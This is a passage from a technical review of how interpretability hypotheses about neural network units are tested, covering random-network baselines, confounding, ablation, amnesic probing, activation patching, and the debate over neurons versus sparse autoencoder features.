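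Random networks mainly help with the last problem. They can't help choose between two hypotheses with identical labels, because every network gives both the same score. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, partly because a network can contain several independent mechanisms, each enough to produce the same behaviour.

According to the paper, many fixes to the field's methods, including limits on probes, cross-validation and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time. This answers those who may think the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics, such as a simpler probe when a probe memorises words, or a better score when a description score rewards trivial features.

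The autoencoder results give both sides some support. A p-value for the average description score would not have revealed what was different about the trained network. Heap and colleagues had to measure the spread over tokens to see it. But the comparison with random networks showed that the original score was inadequate, and any replacement has to pass the same test. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which seems right, since looking through activations for ideas doesn't require 100 random networks. That reason doesn't extend to claims that one of those ideas has been confirmed.

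### Learned or merely present?

The most serious objection to random-network nulls is that a random network may encode the feature the hypothesis describes. In the example with 500 random units, the best unit does respond differently to spaces. Heap and colleagues make a similar point about autoencoders, which may be accurately describing the simple computation that a random network performs. On the information-theoretic view of probing, even a random network's activations contain all the grammatical information in the input, as long as different inputs give different activations.

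This objection is correct, but it affects only some claims. If a researcher claims that activations vary with the hypothesis, shuffled labels are the appropriate null, and a high score in a random network is no reason to withdraw the claim. If the researcher claims that training produced the match, the evidence is the difference between the trained and random networks' scores. "This layer represents parts of speech" could mean either, so the researcher should say which.

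Neither comparison shows whether the network uses the information. A random unit might respond to spaces, and training might leave it almost unchanged while later layers learn to rely on it. The unit would then score no better than the null, yet removing it could ruin the network's predictions. A trained layer can even score below a random one, because training may cause a late layer to discard the current word's identity once it has extracted what it needs to predict the next word.

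If random networks reach 97% on a hypothesis, the trained network can beat them by at most three points, however much it has learned. A better test uses cases where the current token doesn't determine the label. For parts of speech, these could be words such as "light" and "run", with the noun and verb uses balanced for each word. For SQL, the hypothesis could be whether the letter S belongs to a keyword or a column name. Memorising the usual label for each token doesn't help with such examples, but a random network that mixes in earlier tokens may still do better than chance, so the null is still necessary.

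## Changing the input and changing the unit

A unit can match a hypothesis far better than any unit in a random network, yet respond to something that merely accompanies the hypothesized property. It can also respond to the property itself but have no effect on the network's output. Recorded activations alone often can't reveal either problem. Researchers therefore change the input and measure the unit's response to learn what it responds to, then change the unit and measure the network's output to learn whether the unit affects it.

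### Confounding

In an illustration from Yan and colleagues, a neuron that supposedly tracks lung opacity in chest X-rays actually responds to hospital-specific markings. In an invented dataset, hospitals A and B each supply 500 X-rays, but only A marks its images. Lung opacity is present in 400 of the images from A and 100 of those from B. A unit that is active on exactly the marked images would then have a correlation of 0.6 with lung opacity.

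The markings are a confounder because they vary with the hypothesis and could explain the unit's activations instead. If the researcher knows which hospital each image came from, they can correct for this by calculating the score within each hospital. This unit is active on every image from A and on none from B, so within either hospital its activity has no relation to opacity.

That remedy fails if nobody recorded which hospital each image came from, or if every marked image shows opacity and no unmarked one does. The researcher can still paint a marking onto an X-ray from B or cover one on an X-ray from A. Neither edit should change the activation of a unit for lung opacity.

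### A neuron that seemed to change its meaning

A dataset can mislead researchers even when nobody can name the confounder. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked for meaning in the 768 neurons of BERT's last layer. The researchers ran the network on hundreds of thousands of sentences, took one activation per neuron for each sentence, and read the ten sentences that activated each neuron most.

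The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed between datasets, even though the network was the same. In Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket.

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had activated a neuron most strongly or been chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and only 14% of the random sets, so they weren't just imagining patterns. But the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

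Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the datasets occupy different regions of the activation space, and a linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. Second, sentences with similar activations tend to have similar content, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction in a dataset are likely to resemble each other. This would explain why random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did (82%). Third, some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

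Differences in activation strength may be a simpler part of the explanation. When they compared a neuron's ten highest activations on two datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten top sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. The top sentences in a dataset can therefore activate a neuron quite weakly.

Some associations did hold in all four datasets. For 915 common tokens, the researchers sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. By chance this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-token pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four. If the datasets were independent, about 0.5% of pairs would pass in all four, so BERT does seem to have some directions with a stable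 meaning. But more than nine in ten of the associations found in one dataset failed in at least one other.

Testing on held-out data wouldn't have caught the illusion, because the held-out questions would also have come from Quora. A researcher has to score the hypothesis on data from different sources and include inputs that activate the unit weakly.

### Replacing one word

With text, it's easy to edit an input so that the hypothesis changes and most other things stay the same. Sellam and colleagues built such a check into DeepBase. Say a unit scores high for the hypothesis "this word is a coordinating conjunction", and one of the inputs is "He watched Rick and Morty." The check has four steps:

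1. Record the unit's activation on "and".
2. Replace "and" with "or", keeping the words before it. The hypothesis is still true, so the activation should change little.
3. Replace "and" with "chicken" instead. The hypothesis is now false, so the activation should change a lot.
4. Repeat this with many sentences and replacements, and compare the changes from step 2 with those from step 3.

Writing $a(w)$ for the activation when the word $w$ stands in that place, the two changes are

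$$\Delta_{\text{kept}}=a(\text{or})-a(\text{and}),\qquad \Delta_{\text{changed}}=a(\text{chicken})-a(\text{and}).$$

If the unit doesn't track the hypothesis, the two kinds of change should come from the same distribution. DeepBase uses the silhouette score to measure how far apart they are. For each change, let $p$ be its average distance to the other changes of the same kind and $q$ its average distance to those of the other kind. The score is the average of $(q-p)/\max(p,q)$ over all changes. It is close to 1 when the two kinds form separate clusters and around 0 when they overlap.

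The networks in DeepBase read from left to right, so later words can't affect the activation on "and", and the replaced word is the only difference. However, "chicken" differs from "and" in more than the hypothesis. It is longer and much rarer, and "He watched Rick chicken Morty" isn't grammatical. The table shows four imaginary units, with a further replacement, "with", that DeepBase's example doesn't include:

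| What the unit responds to | and | or | chicken | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coordinating conjunctions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the word "and" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| very common words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| words that fit the grammar here | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original check exposes the unit for the word "and", because both replacements switch it off, but the check doesn't distinguish the other three units. Using "with" as a replacement separates the conjunction unit from the last two, because "with" is common and fits the sentence. Which rival hypotheses the check can rule out depends on the replacements, so it helps to list the rivals before choosing them.

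Sellam and colleagues tried the check on their small parenthesis network, in which they had trained four of the 16 units to follow a known hypothesis. For the hypothesis "this character is a parenthesis", they replaced an opening parenthesis with either a closing one, which keeps the hypothesis true, or a digit, which makes it false. The resulting changes in activation formed two clear clusters for the units that DeepBase had selected but overlapped for random units.

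The same check led them to conclude that the units for "the nesting level is 4" had learned to recognise the digit 4. They replaced the 4 with either another digit, which leaves the nesting level unchanged, or an opening parenthesis, which changes it. The activations changed equally in both cases. The conclusion is probably right, but a 2 at nesting level 4 never occurs in this language, so a unit that tracked nesting might also have behaved oddly on such a string.

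### Generating images from a hypothesis

Replacing part of a photograph is harder than replacing a word, but a generative model can produce new images from a description, much as GPT-3.5 supplied phrases for Huang and colleagues' test sentences. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this approach to test neurons in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers. They skip neurons with no clear preference, cluster the images that most strongly activate each remaining neuron, and choose two descriptions for each cluster. A text-to-image model then generates images from each description. The activation rate is the share of those images on which the neuron exceeds a threshold that only 1% of the probing dataset reaches.

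The images that most strongly activated one neuron suggested two descriptions, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 0.98 for the first and 0.26 for the second, so the second was probably wrong.

On the classifier ResNet-50, the method's average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect and 45.0% for Network Dissection. Part of that lead exists because the method discards every description with a below-average activation rate and then averages the rest. Without this step the figure is 72.9%, which is 1.26 times the rate for CLIP-Dissect instead of 1.49 times. Discarding bad descriptions is sensible, but it makes the average a poor basis for comparing methods.

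As with other tests on generated inputs, the activation rate measures only precision, so a neuron that is active on all animals would pass the test for curly coats. The pictures also don't remove confounding. A model that draws a curly dense coat will usually draw it on a dog, so a neuron for dogs could pass too. Pairs of prompts, such as one for a dog with a curly coat and one for the same breed with a smooth coat, would come closer to the word-replacement test.

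Generated pictures can also differ from the network's usual inputs. The average activation rate was 75% for a classifier trained on satellite photographs, which the generated pictures hardly resembled, and 84% for a classifier trained on ordinary scenes.

### Removing units

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks that represent sentences can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. These properties may come from the word embeddings.

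Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a unit. The researcher sets the unit's activation to zero, or to its average, and measures how the output changes. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues used this method to study how important individual neurons are to a network's performance. Ji and colleagues applied it to neuron 39 of ResNet-50, which responds mainly to cats' eyes. Without the neuron, the network lost accuracy mostly on cats and other felines. These losses match the neuron's label, which is good evidence that the network uses it to recognise felines, though this is only one hand-picked neuron.

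When many units are removed at once, a loss of accuracy proves little, because removing enough units of any kind will break a network. Lin and colleagues included controls for this in their study of three audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings. They identified neurons that were specific to a label, such as "angry", in both recordings and written descriptions. For each whole task, such as recognising emotions, they then set its neurons to zero in larger and larger sets and noted the smallest set that caused a lasting loss of more than 10% of the original accuracy.

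In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition declined once 1,618 neurons were removed, while the model's accuracy on three other tasks didn't decline until 71,812 were removed. Many more neurons had to be removed at random to reduce emotion recognition by the same amount. Across the three models and four tasks, the intended task declined before the others in 10 of 12 cases. One of the ten is doubtful because the order held in only 39% of resamples of the test data.

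In another control, Lin and colleagues removed equally large sets of the neurons most specific to the recordings. This did about as much damage as removing the neurons specific to both sound and text, many of which were far less specific to the recordings. A neuron's selectivity therefore did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on it.

They also tested the wording of the hypothesis by describing an angry speaker as "furious". The new wording selected largely the same neurons, and removing them had nearly the same effect, so the neurons don't seem to depend on the word "angry".

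### Removing what a probe can find

Information is often spread over many units, so ablating them one at a time may miss it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove the information itself. They train a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and delete the direction that the probe uses. For activations $x$ and probe weights $w$, the new activations are

$$\tilde x = x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

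Deleting a linear probe's direction from the network's activations makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every input. A second probe may still find the property in another direction, so researchers train one, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. If the network used the property, its output should then be worse.

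They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still identified the right word. The word was visible in the input, so accuracy started at 94%. As a control, they deleted an equal number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
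|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| end of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can read but the network doesn't need after its last layer. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but deleting that information doesn't hurt BERT's performance at all. The test doesn't cover earlier layers, which may still have used it.

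Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy isn't correlated with importance. They found a correlation of only 0.085 between the two rankings, but six properties are far too few to establish that there is no relationship.

The large drops are harder to interpret because deleting 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions leaves very little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties and added two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average activations of all other labels to the average for that label. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear probe could use. Both methods deleted at most 45 directions.

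| Property removed | Original method | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 9 | 5 | 79 | 94 | 87 | 94 |
| detailed part of speech | 15 | 5 | 65 | 94 | 71 | 94 |
| broad part of speech | 73 | 90 | 87 | 94 | 90 | 94 |

The figures are word accuracies in percent, and each random column deletes as many directions as the method to its left. With the original method, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties. This is unsurprising because the repeat needed 765 and 779 deletions for these two, in a layer with 768 dimensions. The gentler methods reduce accuracy less, but deleting the same number of random directions has almost no effect. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical information to identify words, though much less than the original figures suggested.

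Deleting a direction can also delete whatever correlates with the property. If nouns tended to be rarer than other words, a direction that separated nouns from other words might also encode word frequency. Both studies test for this by giving the correct labels back to the network as extra inputs and retraining its output layer. In the repeat, accuracy recovered to about 97% with the gentler methods. This is some evidence that little else was deleted, but it is not conclusive, because Elazar and colleagues found that the extra labels and retraining raised accuracy by three to four points even when they had deleted nothing.

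A network might still use a property even when removing it causes no detectable damage, because these methods remove only what a linear probe can find and may leave a non-linear version in place.

### Two pathways

Removal can also give the wrong answer in a network that anyone can work out by hand. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two units that both copy it, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1:

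$$A=X,\qquad B=X,\qquad Y=A\ \text{OR}\ B.$$

The table gives the output after each intervention.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have a correlation of 1 with the hypothesis "the input is 1", and removing either one alone doesn't change the output. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, although it can't output a 1 without at least one of them.

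Looking for the smallest part of the network that reproduces its behaviour raises a different problem, because either A or B alone is enough. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which to choose, since the two are equally simple and swapping their names leaves the network unchanged.

Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, so the network reads A. An explanation that includes only B would have predicted 0. The same test shows that the network also reads B, and only the explanation that includes both units predicts every row of the table.

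If the output were A AND B instead, the results would be reversed. Setting either unit to 0 when the input is 1 would change the output, but setting either to 1 when the input is 0 would not. A researcher who doesn't know how later layers combine the units therefore needs to both raise and lower the activations.

Real networks have the same kind of redundancy. The paper cites work by McGrath and colleagues on the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a language model compensate when a researcher removes a component. Removing units in pairs would expose a backup like the one in the example, but a layer of 500 units has 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million sets of three. Some backups may also operate only on certain inputs, so a search without those inputs would miss them.

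### Exchanging activations between inputs

Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 gives A the activation it would have had on a different input. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activation of a unit or group of units from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the unit carries the hypothesis value and the network uses it, the output should change as though that value had changed.

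*Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts patching with amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe identified. Removal tests whether the behaviour depends on that information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. In the OR network, either unit alone can switch the output on, so neither is necessary.

Lin and colleagues used a related method, steering, on their audio-language models. They took the difference between a neuron's average activations on written descriptions of two labels, such as "happy" and "sad", and added multiples of it to the neuron's activation while the model processed a recording. Steering the right neurons made Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" for every silent recording, up from 20% without steering. The best of five random sets of neurons reached 45%, so a seemingly large effect could have come from neurons unrelated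 to happiness. Across all three models, steering the chosen neurons worked significantly better than steering the random sets for 42 of 72 labels.

### States the network never produces

Every intervention on a unit risks creating a combination of activations that no real input would produce. If a unit's activation always stays between 5 and 6, setting it to 0 removes information, but it may also make later layers respond in ways they otherwise never would. Replacing the activation with its average, or with one from another input, is usually safer. But even an activation copied from a real input may not fit with the other activations. In the OR network, for example, A and B always agree unless someone intervenes, so replacing only A's activation can create a mismatch that no real input would produce.

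Patching a direction instead of whole units can create a particularly convincing false result. "The Dead Salmons" cites Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who showed in 2023 that such a patch can activate a different pathway from the one that the network normally uses. A small example shows how that can happen. A network has three units and an input $X$ of 0 or 1:

- C copies $X$, and the output depends on it.
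- D copies $X$ too, but nothing reads it.
- E is always 0, although the output would respond strongly if it weren't.

The output is $Y=C+2E$, so normally it equals $X$. The direction that weights D and E equally has the value $(D+E)/2$, which is 0.5 when $X$ is 1 and 0 when $X$ is 0, so it correlates perfectly with the input. To patch this value from an input of 1 into an input of 0, the researcher has to add 0.5 to both D and E. The output becomes $0+2\times0.5=1$. Patching from an input of 0 into an input of 1 subtracts 0.5 from both, and the output becomes $1-1=0$.

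The intervention works perfectly both ways, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network normally uses this direction, because it uses C. The patch took a signal from D, which has no effect on the output, and moved part of it into E, which normally has no signal. Patching D and E as whole units exposes the mistake, because E is then 0 in both runs and the output doesn't change. Checking whether E ever reaches 0.5 on a real input also exposes it.

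One reply is that the direction does control the output, which may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the network. But this control doesn't show how the network normally works.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Interchange interventions can also test a whole algorithm. The researcher writes down the steps the network might follow and uses an alignment map to translate the network's activations into the variables of those steps. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The result depends heavily on which maps the researcher allows.

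Suppose a network receives three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$ and returns the last digit of their sum. The hypothesis is that it first calculates $s$, the last digit of $a+b$, and then adds $c$. In fact, one layer only stores the three digits, and the rest of the network looks up the answer in a table with 1,000 entries.

A flexible map can translate the stored digits $(a,b,c)$ into $(s,a,c)$ without losing information, because $b$ equals $s-a$, plus 10 if the difference is negative. For the input 2, 3, 4, the value of $s$ is 5. Suppose the researcher replaces it with a 7 from another input. The stored digits then translate back to 2, 5, 4, and the table returns 1. The hypothesis also predicts 1, the last digit of $7+4$.

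This works for every possible exchange, so the accuracy is 100%, but the map adds $a$ and $b$, not the network. Checking for strange activations wouldn't help either, because 2, 5, 4 is a normal input.

According to "The Dead Salmons", Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. The obvious response is to restrict the map, as some researchers restrict probes. A map that could only rotate the layer could exchange the ordinary sum $a+b$ by changing both digits by the same amount. In at least half of the exchanges, this would store values such as 3.5, for which the table has no entry. But the restriction would also make it harder to recognise a network that did calculate $s$ but stored it in a non-linear form.

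The paper proposes using more varied interventions and, if several explanations still fit, reporting all of them. It acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates in a large network. It argues that researchers who believe a network implements one true algorithm, and so might find this proposal too cautious, still need evidence that fits one algorithm and not its rivals. For the digit network, exchanging only the stored value of $b$ would provide some of this evidence. The exchange would change the answer in a layer that stores the three digits, but a layer that had already replaced $a$ and $b$ with their sum would have no separate $b$ to exchange.

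## Neurons, directions and learned features as units

In the digit network, the result depended on whether the researcher exchanged one stored digit or a combination of several. The same choice comes up before any intervention, because the researcher has to decide which numbers to compare with the hypothesis. For a layer with activations $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, the usual candidates are a neuron, a direction and a sparse autoencoder feature:

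$$x_i,\qquad w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad f_j(x)=\max(0,\;e_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

A direction can have any weights $w$, but a feature's weights $e_j$ come from training the autoencoder without using the hypothesis. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild $x$ as a sum $\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j$ in which only a few of the $f_j$ are above zero.

A neuron is also a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. The best direction therefore can't score worse than the best neuron on the data used for fitting, so a higher score on that data is no evidence that directions are better units.

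### More candidates, more matches

Suppose a layer has 250 neurons, there are 500 independent inputs, and the hypothesis is unrelated to the layer. The best neuron will typically have a correlation of about 0.13 with the hypothesis, positive or negative. The best of a million independent features would reach about 0.22. A direction fitted by least squares would reach about 0.71, because 250 free weights can explain about half the variance in 500 random labels. With 499 neurons, the fit would be perfect. On new inputs, all three correlations should be close to zero.

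Fitting a direction amounts to searching through infinitely many units, so scoring the result on new data matters even more than it does when choosing the best of many neurons or features.

A large autoencoder also has an advantage that remains when the units are tested on new data, because a million features can include one for a rare concept that no neuron separates from everything else. If the best of a million features beats the best of 4,000 neurons, this could be because features are better units or because there are 250 times as many of them.

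### Rotating the layer

An experiment in Network Dissection avoids this problem. Bau and colleagues tested whether neurons match concepts better than random directions in the same layer do. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places and applied a random rotation to their activations, which keeps all the information in the layer.

The 256 new units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the old ones, and partial rotations lowered the number gradually. The number of candidates, the labels and the measure stayed the same, so the loss must come from the change of basis (the set of directions that serve as units). If interpretable directions were common, the new units should have matched about as many concepts as the old ones.

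By contrast, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, according to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators saw patterns for random directions in BERT's last layer as often as for neurons. Both studies relied on people looking at examples, which is a much looser test than measuring overlap with labelled pixels.

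Whether single units are meaningful may also depend on where they are in the network. Each transformer block contains an MLP, whose hidden units are what most researchers mean by neurons. The block adds the MLP's output to a running total called the residual stream, which later blocks read through weighted sums. The MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons before that step would change what the network computes. The coordinates of the residual stream have no such step, and to a first approximation the network would work equally well with all of them rotated. There is therefore much more reason to expect meaning in single MLP neurons than in single coordinates of the residual stream. The 768 "neurons" of BERT's last layer are roughly residual stream coordinates.

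### The argument against neurons

Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in Inception v1, an early vision network, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Because many neurons are polysemantic like this one, it concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation is superposition, which rests on four premises:

1. A network can do its task better by tracking more concepts than a layer has dimensions.
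2. It represents each concept as a direction, so a weighted sum can read the concept.
3. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.
4. Most concepts are absent from most inputs, so concepts with slightly overlapping directions seldom interfere.

If all four are true, a network gains by storing more concepts than it has neurons, so many neurons must take part in representing several concepts. A method that looks for a few active directions out of many might recover the concepts, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do that.

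Two neurons are enough to show how it works. They store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| R | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer reads P by taking the value of neuron 1 and replacing negative numbers with zero. This gives 1 for P alone and 0 for Q or R alone. If P and Q occur together, the reading falls to 0.5. When each concept is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, overlap with Q or R affects only about 2% of the inputs that contain P. Neither neuron has a single meaning, although the layer stores all three concepts in a usable form.

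The third premise is a mathematical fact. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The others are empirical claims, and evidence of polysemantic neurons doesn't establish them, since superposition is only one explanation of polysemanticity. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) accepts that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but doubts that it occurs in MLP neurons. Her reasons include the interference noise that superposition would cause if it happened everywhere, and the greater need for compression in the residual stream. If she is right, learned features could be the better units in the residual stream, and neurons could be better in the MLP.

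Researchers also need a standard for calling a neuron polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* requires that the neuron activate strongly for two distinct concepts and that intervening on those activations influence the behaviour associated with both. By that standard, a neuron that responds to cats and cars but affects only the output for cats is not polysemantic. Most evidence for polysemanticity covers only what neurons respond to. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, reports a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The neuron's description still scored 0.93, so a high description score doesn't rule out several meanings.

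Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, produced polysemantic neurons under controlled conditions. They first trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, GPT-4o mini separated active from inactive examples with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. They then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, so compressing a layer can produce severe polysemanticity. The researchers imposed this compression, and how much of it occurs in ordinary training remains an open question.

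### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison of neurons and features in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They then took a random subset of features from an autoencoder with about a million features and calculated each one's correlation with every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

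Searching through so many neurons can only raise the best correlation, so this result is good evidence that most features are not copies of single neurons. It doesn't show whether features or neurons are easier to interpret. A neuron could match a hypothesis perfectly even if the autoencoder never learned a corresponding feature.

In a comparison of interpretability, manual inspection of 50 random neurons and 50 random features showed that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus then wrote descriptions for 100 of each and used them to predict activations on held-out text. The features scored significantly higher on average. They also scored higher when Claude rated, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated a unit fitted its description.

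Those ratings measure specificity, how reliably the concept is present when the unit is active. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found it harder to measure sensitivity, how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. Features also have an advantage because they are rarely active, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Such units are often easy to describe even in random networks, so the higher scores don't establish that features are closer to the steps of the model's computation.

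### The case for neurons

Four pieces of work in 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They differ a lot in what they measure.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units a language model needs for a particular behaviour. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones and replaced the activations of all others with averages. If $m$ is the preference for the right verb, the faithfulness of the remaining circuit is

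$$\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing kept})}.$$

About 200 of the more than 450,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them almost eliminated the preference. Circuits built from neurons were as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. Earlier studies found that neurons did much worse, partly because those studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits built from output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger, which fits the earlier point about where single coordinates should matter.

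However, the units in a small circuit don't need to have clear meanings, and subject-verb agreement may be an unusually tidy case. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same model for groups of up to 128 neurons that recur across millions of ordinary prompts. On 10.3% of held-out prompts, some group could account for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Their search could easily miss groups, so they don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit, but the result doesn't come close to showing that most behaviour is sparse in neurons.

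*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the broadest claim. Cammarata also co-wrote the 2023 GPT-2 XL study in which most neuron descriptions scored poorly. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, it estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

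Cammarata also re-examined the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neurons had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones. This counts against the view that a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated concepts, at least in vision.

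Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on how far down the audit goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as the neuron expanding to related concepts, which may be a fair account of how it developed, but a hypothesis function for "contains iy" would miss the phrase. Even if 90% of poles mainly detect one thing, far fewer may match a rule that someone could write down in advance.

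The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more detailed tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, another language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient because random text seldom resembles the description, so even a description that is much too broad could do well.

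A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so a full account of any one prediction involves more neurons in the largest model. The reply did not test the 90% estimate.

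In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons do rather than what activates them. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

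One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and the automatic description of those inputs doesn't mention John, but its output has one simple meaning. A researcher could test this with a hypothesis function that is 1 wherever "John" is a likely next token, even if the word hasn't appeared yet.

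This finding is compatible with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but it implies that some of those inputs seem unrelated because the hypotheses describe only the text the model has already read. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons chosen by both their inputs and their outputs to detect harmful text. These neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

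### Splitting a neuron by sign

Separating the two poles can completely change a score. Suppose that a neuron has activation 1 on five French texts, −4 on 20 pieces of computer code, and 0 on 75 other texts. The correlations are:

| Unit | French | Code |
|---|---|---|
| whole neuron, $a$ | 0.24 | −0.99 |
| positive pole, $\max(0,a)$ | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| negative pole, $\max(0,-a)$ | −0.11 | 1.00 |

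The large negative activations account for most of the neuron's variance, so the whole neuron looks like a poor detector of French even though its positive pole detects French perfectly. AUC for French would have been 1 even without the split, because the French texts have the highest activations. Network Dissection uses only the highest activations, so it would find what the positive pole detects and miss what the negative pole detects.

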